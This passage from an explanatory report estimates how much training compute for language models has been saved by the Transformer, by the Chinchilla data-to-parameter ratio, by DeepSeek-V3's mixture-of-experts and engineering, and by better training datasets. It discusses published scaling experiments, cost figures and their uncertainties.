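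Both rates are correct, but a forecast of the affordability date needs the cost of one fixed target. For that target, the switch to Transformers saves compute once, when developers adopt it. The gain rises in later years only because each year's model is larger and would have been harder to match with an LSTM. A forecaster who took 63% a year as the rate at which a particular model gets cheaper would be counting a one-time saving repeatedly.

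Forethought notes that a scale-dependent algorithm causes a larger jump the later it is discovered, if budgets have grown in the meantime. The formula implies that if developers had already been training LSTMs with 10²² FLOP when the Transformer was invented, the cost of matching those models would have fallen by a factor in the hundreds.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated as 6*ND*, and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷. The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about five orders of magnitude higher. An LSTM that needed 352 times that budget would take 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest one trained. Epoch AI's survey calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and notes that the exponents might change at larger scale. Even the 29x figure seems to rest on a modest extension of the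 LSTM's line, since the fitted constants give only about 14x at the largest LSTM.

Over such distances, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360x from 2012 to 2023 for all the innovations they consider, of which the switch from LSTMs makes up 72% on a logarithmic scale. When they made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, and kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Without that constraint, changing the exponents gave totals from 17x to 2.16 million x, but the resulting lines no longer match the measured losses. Varying the assumed floor of 1.9 from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the exponents and the total relatively little.

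Earlier studies disagree about whether the architecture affects the exponent. According to the MIT team's review, Droppo and Elibol found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs on speech, but Bansal and colleagues found that the slope differed little among several machine translation designs, one of which mixed LSTM and Transformer parts.

The LSTM may also have done worse than it could have. The team tried some obvious changes, but they didn't help. LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one at every size, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, and the team acknowledges that more thorough tuning at every size could improve the LSTM's slope. Researchers similarly long thought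 SGD much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until Srećković and colleagues (2025) closed most of the gap by using very small batches of data. The distance over which the LSTM learns deserves a test. During training, its error signal travelled back over only 32 tokens, a setting taken from a 2017 recipe, and this may have prevented it from learning longer dependencies.

A redesigned LSTM, called xLSTM, has since done much better. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 dense Transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 2. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and took between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, a range that covers the budgets the MIT team could reach only by extrapolation. Throughout that range, the best xLSTMs had a lower loss than the best Transformers trained with the same compute. The Transformer's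 compute-equivalent gain over xLSTM is therefore less than one.

The xLSTM still carries a memory from token to token, but its cells can process a sequence in parallel during training. Like a Transformer, it alternates layers that move information between tokens with layers that process each token separately. Beck and colleagues attribute its advantage to recurrence needing less compute than attention, which leaves more compute for a larger model. Their main comparison used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention needs a lot of compute, and a training recipe developed for an earlier xLSTM. Some of them, including Sepp Hochreiter, one of the inventors of the original LSTM, also work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. An independent comparison would therefore be valuable.

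If the result holds, recurrence itself does not explain why the old LSTM scaled badly. The cause may be the design of its memory cell or the simple network around it. The 352x would then be the Transformer's gain over one particular old design, and without the Transformer, researchers might have achieved some of that gain by improving the LSTM.

The experiments also don't measure the effect of better data, since every model trained on the same collection of text. Gundlach and colleagues add estimates from other papers. At the 5.3 threshold, they multiply their 7.9x by about 3x for better datasets, 2x for mixture-of-experts and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens, for a total of about 76x. At the 2023 budget, they leave out the data and token factors and get 3,360x, which is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x from the historical record. They suggest that data selection, better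 tokenization, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. Better data might also change the exponents, in which case results from one collection of text would not carry over to another.

### Two years of progress or sixty-fold?

Two accounts of Ho and colleagues' historical study seem to contradict each other. *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, a summary by MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes the Transformer as worth almost two years of algorithmic progress, as Ho and colleagues do themselves. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study for a gain of 60x. At the historical rate of about 3x a year, 60x would be 3.7 years of progress.

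The two-year figure is the study's own result. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 7.2x in the March 2024 version, with a 95% interval of 3.3x to 45.7x, and 9.6x in the later conference version. At 3x a year, those gains are equal to 1.8 and 2.1 years of progress. The 60x probably comes from the same part of the March version, which cites a 61x gain that Hernandez and Brown found in 2020. They compared a 2017 Transformer with a 2014 translation model on English-to-French translation. That comparison covers only one task, and it includes three years of other improvements as well as the change of architecture.

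A gap remains between the 7x to 10x in the historical record and the 77x or more in the extrapolation. Much of it may come from Ho and colleagues' assumption that the Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale (4.6% in the March version), with the same exponents for all architectures. Their estimate therefore hardly changes with compute, from 6.6x at 10²² FLOP to 7.2x at 10²⁵. An equation of this form could not have detected the growth in the Transformer's gain that the MIT experiments suggest.

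The Transformer's advantage may also depend on the length of the text. Ho and colleagues did not control for length, and they cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) as a reason to think Transformers may gain more over recurrent networks on passages of more than 1,000 tokens. The MIT experiments used 128-token passages, so they would also miss most of such an effect.

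The translation results in the original Transformer paper allow a check at 2017 scale without extrapolation. Sanderson and colleagues compared the compute used to train systems with similar scores. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP where an earlier system had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of 23x. The larger one took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and roughly matched a system that had taken 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of 52x. The second figure probably overstates the gain from architecture, because the older system was an ensemble, several models trained separately and used together. Even so, a gain of 20x to 50x is closer to the extrapolated 77x than to the historical 7x to 10x. At 3x a year, a gain of 20x to 77x equals about three to four years of progress, so the jump was probably larger for frontier developers in 2017 than the two-year figure implies.

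## From Kaplan to Chinchilla: a jump from correcting the ratio of data to model size

Apart from the Transformer, the only gain in the MIT team's reconstruction that grows with scale came from correcting mistaken advice. From early 2020 to early 2022, the best published advice was to spend extra compute mostly on larger models and only a little on more text. The factor of 3.7 mentioned earlier is an estimate of the efficiency lost by following that advice at the 2023 budget.

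### One budget, two ways to spend it

For each token it reads, a Transformer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes roughly

*C* = 6*ND*

On a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. With 10²¹ FLOP, a developer can train a 1-billion-parameter model on 167 billion tokens, or a 10-billion-parameter model on 17 billion tokens.

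The scaling law introduced earlier shows what is at stake in the choice:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

The term with *N* is the loss from having too small a model, and the term with *D* is the loss from having too little text. Substituting *D* = *C*/6*N* and setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when *αA*/*N*^*α* = *βB*/*D*^*β*. The best *N* therefore grows as *C*^(*β*/(*α*+*β*)) and the best *D* as *C*^(*α*/(*α*+*β*)). If *α* and *β* are about equal, both should grow with the square root of the budget.

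Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reached a different answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the amount of text only as *C*^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Developers took this seriously. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

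### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent for model size as 0.50 from the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, 0.49 from models of different sizes trained on the same budget, and 0.46 by fitting the formula above. Model size and text should therefore grow about equally, each by roughly 3.2 times when the budget grows tenfold.

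By these estimates, the best model for Gopher's training compute would have only 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team trained a model at the upper end of that range, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter compared with Gopher's 1.1. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of MMLU questions correctly, and Gopher answered 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

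The two runs took about equal compute. The 6*ND* approximation gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, but a more exact count gives 6.3 × 10²³ for Gopher. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of text. With more than four times as much training text, it was also more likely to have seen some of the test material. In a smaller, better-controlled experiment at 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 4.7 billion parameters, the size they derived from Kaplan's paper, and one of 2.8 billion, the size they recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

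### How much compute the old allocation wasted

These experiments show that the new ratio is better, but not how much compute it saves, because nobody used it to train a model with just enough compute to match Gopher. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving by assuming that the formula is correct, with the constants that Hoffmann's team had fitted (*E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34, *β* = 0.28). They worked out the loss under Kaplan's allocation, then the smallest amount of compute that could reach the same loss.

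On a small budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 270 million parameters trained on 6.2 billion tokens. The optimum is about 230 million parameters and 7.3 billion tokens. Both have a predicted loss of 2.99 to 3.00, so following Kaplan's rule wastes almost no compute at this scale.

With 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 220 billion parameters trained on only 75 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 2.12, of which 0.06 comes from the limited model size and 0.37 from the limited training text. A model of 6 billion parameters trained on 390 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. At the mid-range prices used earlier, the cost falls from about $220,000 to $31,000.

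| Budget under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain with the original constants | Gain with corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 10²¹ | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| 1.3 × 10²² (the 2023 budget) | 3.7x | 2.3x |
| 10²³ | 7x | 4x |
| 10²⁴ | 18x | 8x |

The corrected constants come from a re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) uses both the corrected and the original constants. Hoffmann's fitted formula favoured smaller models and more text than his team's other two methods did. The re-analysis removes most of that disagreement, so the lower estimates of the gains are probably more accurate.

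Gundlach and colleagues say that the gain stays below 10x across much of the range of compute in use. The largest models fall outside that range, since by the paper's formula the gain passes 10x at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than was used to train GPT-3. At large budgets, the gain roughly triples with every tenfold rise in compute, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM only about doubles. But it is hard to imagine developers following Kaplan's rule that far, because at 10²⁵ FLOP it would mean training a model of more than 6 trillion parameters on about 260 billion tokens.

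### Why the mistake lasted two years

Kaplan's team had worked with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and at that scale a wrong ratio wastes little compute. They calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute than one of the ideal size. A researcher who checked the rule on small models would have found little wrong with it. The waste was serious at large scale, but developers could usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they had nothing to compare it with.

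Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that their scaling laws must break down at or before about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, because two of their trends contradict each other there. They gave the figure an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. That much compute seemed remote in 2020, but Chinchilla's budget two years later was close to it.

Hoffmann's team blamed the learning-rate schedule. A developer normally lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, and Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so models that stopped early never got the benefit. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounts for very little. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the suspected faults one at a time, with these results on one of their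 two datasets:

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.50 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to account for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates of its weights.

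The last layer turns the model's internal signals into a prediction for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% in the larger models tested and by about 90% in the smallest. The warmup, a period at the start when the learning rate rises gradually, lasted 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to get past it. The batch size was also too large for them, which left only a few hundred updates in a run. These faults made small models look as if they needed a lot of text, so the amount of text needed seemed to grow slowly with scale. Their effects on the relationship between compute and loss partly cancelled out, so it looked much as it did after all the corrections, which made the faults hard to notice.

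Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's scaling law, left out the embedding parameters (the table that converts tokens into numbers) as Kaplan's team had done, and simulated models over Kaplan's range of sizes. Fitting a power law to the results gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Embeddings are a large share of a small model and a negligible share of a large one, so leaving them out distorts the trend at the small sizes Kaplan's team measured. Pearce and Song did not identify the warmup problem, but they agree with Porian and colleagues that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause.

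Finding the mistake originally took hundreds of runs, and proving it at full scale took one more run of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about $1.3 million at the prices used earlier. In hindsight, it could have been much cheaper. Porian's final experiment and its tuning took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly $800, and predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's budget to within 15%. Porian's team knew what answer to look for, and without the full-scale Chinchilla run, few developers might have trusted such a long extrapolation. Still, the main obstacle was that nobody had set up the small experiments correctly, rather than the price of running them.

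### A jump that fits in one sentence

Chinchilla had essentially the same architecture as Gopher and needed no new kind of chip. The improvement was very easy to copy because it was a rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, that anyone who read the paper could apply to their next training run. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher and, because it was smaller, was cheaper to run and fine-tune.

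The follower does need more text. By the rule of thumb, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP calls for about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, almost twenty times as much text as GPT-3 used. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio minimises only training loss for a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because a smaller model costs less to run each time someone uses it. A small group that only wants to reach a given capability once has less reason to depart from the ratio.

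### Did developers follow Kaplan's ratio?

The 3.7x gain applies to a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which recipe the developers used. Published model sizes suggest that the developers of the best-known models did not follow the rule closely. For Gopher's budget, the rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it gives over 700 billion parameters and about 115 billion tokens, a far higher ratio of parameters to tokens than DeepMind chose. For GPT-3's budget, it gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

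Ho and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. GPT-3 used 1.7 tokens per parameter and Google's PaLM 1.44, which they describe as close to Kaplan's recommendation. The disagreement probably arises because Kaplan's paper contains more than one formula. Ho and colleagues minimised a loss function of *N* and *D*, and Kaplan's paper includes a function of this kind, fitted to show when a model starts to overfit its training text. At GPT-3's budget, that function has its minimum at about 170 billion parameters and 310 billion tokens, almost exactly what OpenAI used. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate a smaller gain, from 1.75x for models the size of GPT-2 to 4x for PaLM, for which Gundlach's formula would give about 26x.

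A more direct way to estimate the historical gain is to put the models' actual sizes into Hoffmann's formula and calculate how much compute the best allocation would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Gain available, original constants | Gain available, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0x | 1.6x |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.9x | 2.0x |
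| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 6.3x | 3.0x |

For Gopher, the calculation that assumes Kaplan's rule would have given 13x with the original constants, so the assumption about what developers did matters more here than the choice of constants. On a trend of 3x a year, a gain of 3.7x equals about fourteen months of progress and just qualifies as a jump, while a gain of 2x equals less than eight months and is too small to qualify.

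## Mixture-of-experts and DeepSeek-V3: a price shock made of several smaller gains

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and put the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million. The model scored about as well as American models that had cost far more. DeepSeek had combined several techniques, two of them from its previous model, and not all of them reduce training compute. Many people nonetheless concluded that the price of a capable model had suddenly collapsed.

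### Computing only part of the model

In each layer of a Transformer, a feed-forward network follows attention and processes each token separately. A dense model passes every token through this entire network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores every expert for each token, sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The model can therefore hold many more parameters without doing more operations per token.

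As DeepSeek-AI (2024), in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, explains, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 256 experts, of which the router picks eight, and one shared expert that processes every token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count towards training compute:

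6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training a dense model with 671 billion parameters on the same text would take 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times as much. The dense model would probably perform better, so the compute-equivalent gain is likely less than 18x. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) assumes that a sparse model is unlikely to beat a dense one with the same total number of parameters. If so, sparsity could have reduced the compute needed by a factor of at most about 18.

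The router can also fail by sending most tokens to a few experts. The rest then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias when the expert had too many tokens and raising it when it had too few.

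### The sum behind the $5.6 million

DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and needed 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

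Some readers suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs. Epoch AI checked the figures against the model's size and found them plausible and, if anything, high for a model of this design. At the mid-range prices used earlier, the same number of operations would cost $7.4 million.

However, the sum excludes salaries and, according to DeepSeek, earlier research and trial runs. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that DeepSeek had not actually rented the servers. According to unconfirmed press reports, the company had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion. If final runs took the same share of research and development compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, all such compute for V3 would have cost about $25 million to $45 million.

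The table also omits the cost of training one of the DeepSeek-R1 models, whose outputs DeepSeek used in post-training to help teach V3 to reason. Only the base model, before post-training, comes close to being trained from scratch.

### What each technique saved

Mixture-of-experts lowers the number of operations. DeepSeek's other main techniques mostly raise the number of operations that a dollar buys, or save memory.

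To use attention, a model has to keep two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. V3's multi-head latent attention compresses them into one much shorter list. This mainly helps when people use the model, because long conversations take up less memory. Its effect on training cost is unclear. In DeepSeek's tests on the previous model, V2, the method performed better than other ways of saving this memory, but Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results.

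The speedup from low-precision arithmetic has a more definite limit. DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. It kept higher precision for the sensitive parts, including attention and the router, so the whole run sped up by less than 2x. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

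Most of the engineering dealt with the communication that mixture-of-experts requires. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another. Epoch AI calculated that delivering tokens to their experts in the forward pass alone could take 11 days of a 55-day run on the slower of the cluster's two networks. With the return trips and the backward pass, communication alone could take longer than the whole run did. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the work so that the chips computed while data was in transit. Communication would otherwise have taken about as long as computation, so the overlap made training up to twice as fast.

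V3 also learned to predict the token after next, which improved results somewhat but added about 2% to training compute, according to Graphcore's *DeepSeek-V3 & DeepSeek-R1 Technical Reports*. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that it is debatable which technique contributed most.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on a similar amount of text to V3. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's count and 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, which have the same peak speed as V3's H800s but faster connections. That is 1.23 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, the same as for V3's pre-training. V3's 8-bit arithmetic and engineering therefore only made up for the slower connections and the extra communication. V3 took 11 times fewer chip-hours because its training required 12 times fewer operations.

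Further savings from engineering are limited too. Epoch AI estimated that V3's training ran its chips at about 23% of their peak speed, so even perfect use would cut the cost by only a factor of about four. Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such optimizations always have a limit, because no chip can run faster than its peak speed.

### Does the gain from sparsity grow with scale?

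Byrnes allows a gain of 3x for mixture-of-experts, rather than the 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, because a commenter pointed out refinements in DeepSeek's version that the 2x might not cover. An earlier DeepSeek model falls between these figures. It matched a dense model of 7 billion parameters with 2.8 billion active parameters, about 2.5x fewer. Neither a 2x nor a 3x gain counts as a jump on a trend of 3x a year.

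More recent experiments suggest that the gain is larger in big runs. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group, with budgets from about 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They held the operations per token fixed and varied the number of experts, so that the share of experts in use ranged from 100% down to 0.8%. At every budget, a smaller share gave a lower loss. They also found that the advantage over dense models increased with compute, and fitted a formula to it. For a design that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time, with experts of the best size, the formula gives these gains:

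| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.9x |
| 10²⁰ | 4.5x |
| 10²² | 7.2x |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain from mixture-of-experts by about 1.26, compared with 1.9 for the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. Tian and colleagues checked the prediction for 10²² FLOP with one pair of models trained on the same trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion, which needs about seven times as much compute. This single comparison came from a company developing its own mixture-of-experts models, but it tested the formula well beyond the compute budgets used to fit it.

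With V3's own design and compute, the formula gives a gain of about 12x. That would explain the whole difference in compute between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, leaving no gain from better data or better attention. A gain of 3x would leave a factor of about four for everything else. The 12x is much less certain than the 7.2x, since V3's run was about 10,000 times larger than the largest in the main experiments. The gain also has to stop growing at some point, since for V3's design the formula passes the 18x ceiling at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

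Even a gain of 12x would have come in stages. Researchers built mixture-of-experts language models as early as 2017, and DeepSeek had already used its version of the method and its compressed attention in V2, earlier in 2024. Much of the delay occurred because such models were hard to train efficiently on thousands of chips.

### A sudden fall or an expected one?

The case for a sudden fall in cost rested on a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When V3 came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that developers could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million, and quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that V3 used "~11X less compute" than Meta's model. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that V3 might change the economics of training. When R1 followed in January 2025, Nvidia's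 share price fell by about 17%.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier. He put the usual fall in cost at about 4x a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was not as good, which he estimated was worth another factor of two, so it should have cost up to eight times less than Sonnet. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost $20 million to $50 million and V3 was 3.6 to 9 times cheaper, about what he expected.

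The argument depends on numbers that outsiders cannot check. Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, the factor of two is his own judgement, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek. Without that factor, a ninefold saving would be well ahead of his trend. Byrnes also suspects that the 4x counts some progress twice. When a company buys more chips, its efficiency drops, and the engineering that merely restores it may look like a new gain.

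Training compute is a better basis for comparison than price because it doesn't depend on rental prices or accounting conventions. The table compares the actual savings with those expected from two of the trends discussed earlier.

| Compared with | Months before V3 | Times V3's compute | Expected at 3x a year | Expected at 10x a year | V3's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 6x | 7x | 56x | Better |
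| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 2x | 2x | 5x | Much better |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 12x | 1.6x | 2.6x | Similar or better |

The estimate for GPT-4 is rough, and V3 outperformed it, so a model that only matched GPT-4 would have needed even less compute than V3 did. Still, V3's saving looks ordinary compared with GPT-4 and huge compared with Llama 3.1 405B. The difference probably comes from Meta's model. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B cost about $62 million to train, more than Amodei's description implies for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month earlier. Much of the apparent drop may therefore be a gap between Meta's training recipe and better recipes that other companies had not published.

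OpenAI's GPT-4o would be a closer match in ability and date, but OpenAI has not published its training compute. A commenter on the forum post *Simple reasons for DeepSeek V3 and R1 efficiencies* guessed that GPT-4o used perhaps 16 times as much as V3. If that were right, V3 would be well ahead of either trend.

Two broader analyses fit Amodei's account better. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Differences in training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance among the best models. Below the frontier, however, some developers needed much less compute than others to reach the same performance. A cheap model from an efficient developer can therefore look like a sudden change in the whole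 field.

V3 was probably close to the existing trend for the leading laboratories, and none of its techniques was a new jump by itself. The change was much more abrupt for anyone who relied on published methods. In July 2024, the best-documented way to reach this level of performance took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and five months later DeepSeek described one that took 3.3 × 10²⁴. A forecast for a small group has to be based on the best method the group can find, which may improve in larger steps than the best method in existence.

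### Costs since DeepSeek-V3

More recent figures for developers of open-weight models come mainly from stock-exchange filings, which Denain and Wu analysed in March 2026. Their estimates imply that a year's final training runs cost about $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. Each sum covers several models, so single runs costing millions of dollars were still normal for such companies in 2025. The leading developers had much more money, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute that year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

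Not all developers adopted DeepSeek's published methods right away. In Denain and Wu's sample, MiniMax-M2 was the only model whose developer reported training in 8-bit precision.

The filings give spending for a whole company, so the cost of any one model has to be estimated. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but the number of training tokens has to come from the developer. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, Denain and Wu could only estimate that the final run cost between $5 million and $51 million.

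## Better training data: a large gain that built up year by year

The main experiments on architecture compared models trained on the same text, so they could not show how much compute better text saves. Beren Millidge, the technical head of the open-model developer Zyphra, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text saves more compute than anything else. Millidge pointed out that architectures and training methods changed little between 2022 and 2024, while datasets changed a great deal. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributed almost entirely to data.

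Millidge compared this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages. Qwen3's also included huge numbers of mathematics problems, programs and multiple-choice questions much like those in the benchmarks. But Qwen3's dataset is also larger, and training on more text takes more compute, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge admitted to having no detailed evidence and proposed training models with an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, using equal compute, to see where the gains come from.

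### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Thirteen months later, Patel and Han (2026) reported a larger version of that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the architecture, the optimizer and all other settings except the data) and one public dataset. They then trained models using combinations of the two.

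The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model that the Allen Institute for AI described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web. Its makers chose what to keep using a classifier they had trained to predict which text would improve a model.

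The largest runs each took 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $22 at the mid-range prices used earlier. Patel and Han ranked the models using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They could not rank them by their loss on one fixed text because the models were trained on different kinds of text.

Over six years, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and better model recipes gave 3.7x. The 3.7x excludes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer.

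| Improvement | Gain, 2019–2025 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both, if the two gains multiplied | 44x | 1.88x |
| Both, at the joint rate Patel and Han report | 15x | 1.57x |

### Why 12 times 3.7 came to 15

Patel and Han write that the two gains are mostly independent, because a model that simply adds an effect for the recipe to an effect for the dataset explains 88% of the variance in scores. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, adding effects on the score means multiplying compute gains. The newest recipe on the newest data should then need 44 times less compute than the oldest recipe on the oldest data, but Patel and Han's joint rate compounds to only 15 times less.

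The two findings are compatible, because an additive model can fit the whole grid well even if the gains overlap heavily in one corner. Suppose each gain builds up steadily over the seven versions, and the overlap grows as both sides improve, until the newest pair reaches 15x instead of 44x. An additive model would still explain 97% of the variance over the 49 combinations, since most of them lie far from that corner. The measured 88% is lower still, so it doesn't rule out a large overlap. Patel and Han trained only one model for each cell, so the unexplained 12% could be overlap, noise or both.

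The conversion from scores to compute could also account for some of the gap. Suppose tenfold compute adds two points for an old pair and four points for a new one, and the new pair scores four points higher at the same budget. The old pair would need 100 times as much compute to make up that four-point lead, but cutting the new pair's compute only tenfold would erase the same lead.

The overlap also affects the claim that progress is mostly data, because data's share depends on which gain is counted first. If data is counted first, it gives a 12.0x gain and better recipes add only another 1.25x. If recipes are counted first, they give 3.7x and better data adds about 4x. On a logarithmic scale, data's share of the joint gain is 92% in the first case and 52% in the second. A forecaster who wants the combined saving should use the joint gain of 15x rather than multiply the separate gains, which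 would count the overlap twice.

Even so, 1.57x a year is slow compared with the 3x and 6x estimates for training from scratch. At 1.57x, a hundredfold fall in compute takes about ten years. The experiment leaves out post-training, and at 10¹⁹ FLOP it would miss most of any gain that grows with scale.

### The search for a single big year

To count as a jump against a trend of 3x a year, a new dataset would have to cut the compute needed by more than a factor of three. The average step was half that size, and the yearly results are too noisy to tell with confidence whether any single step was much larger.

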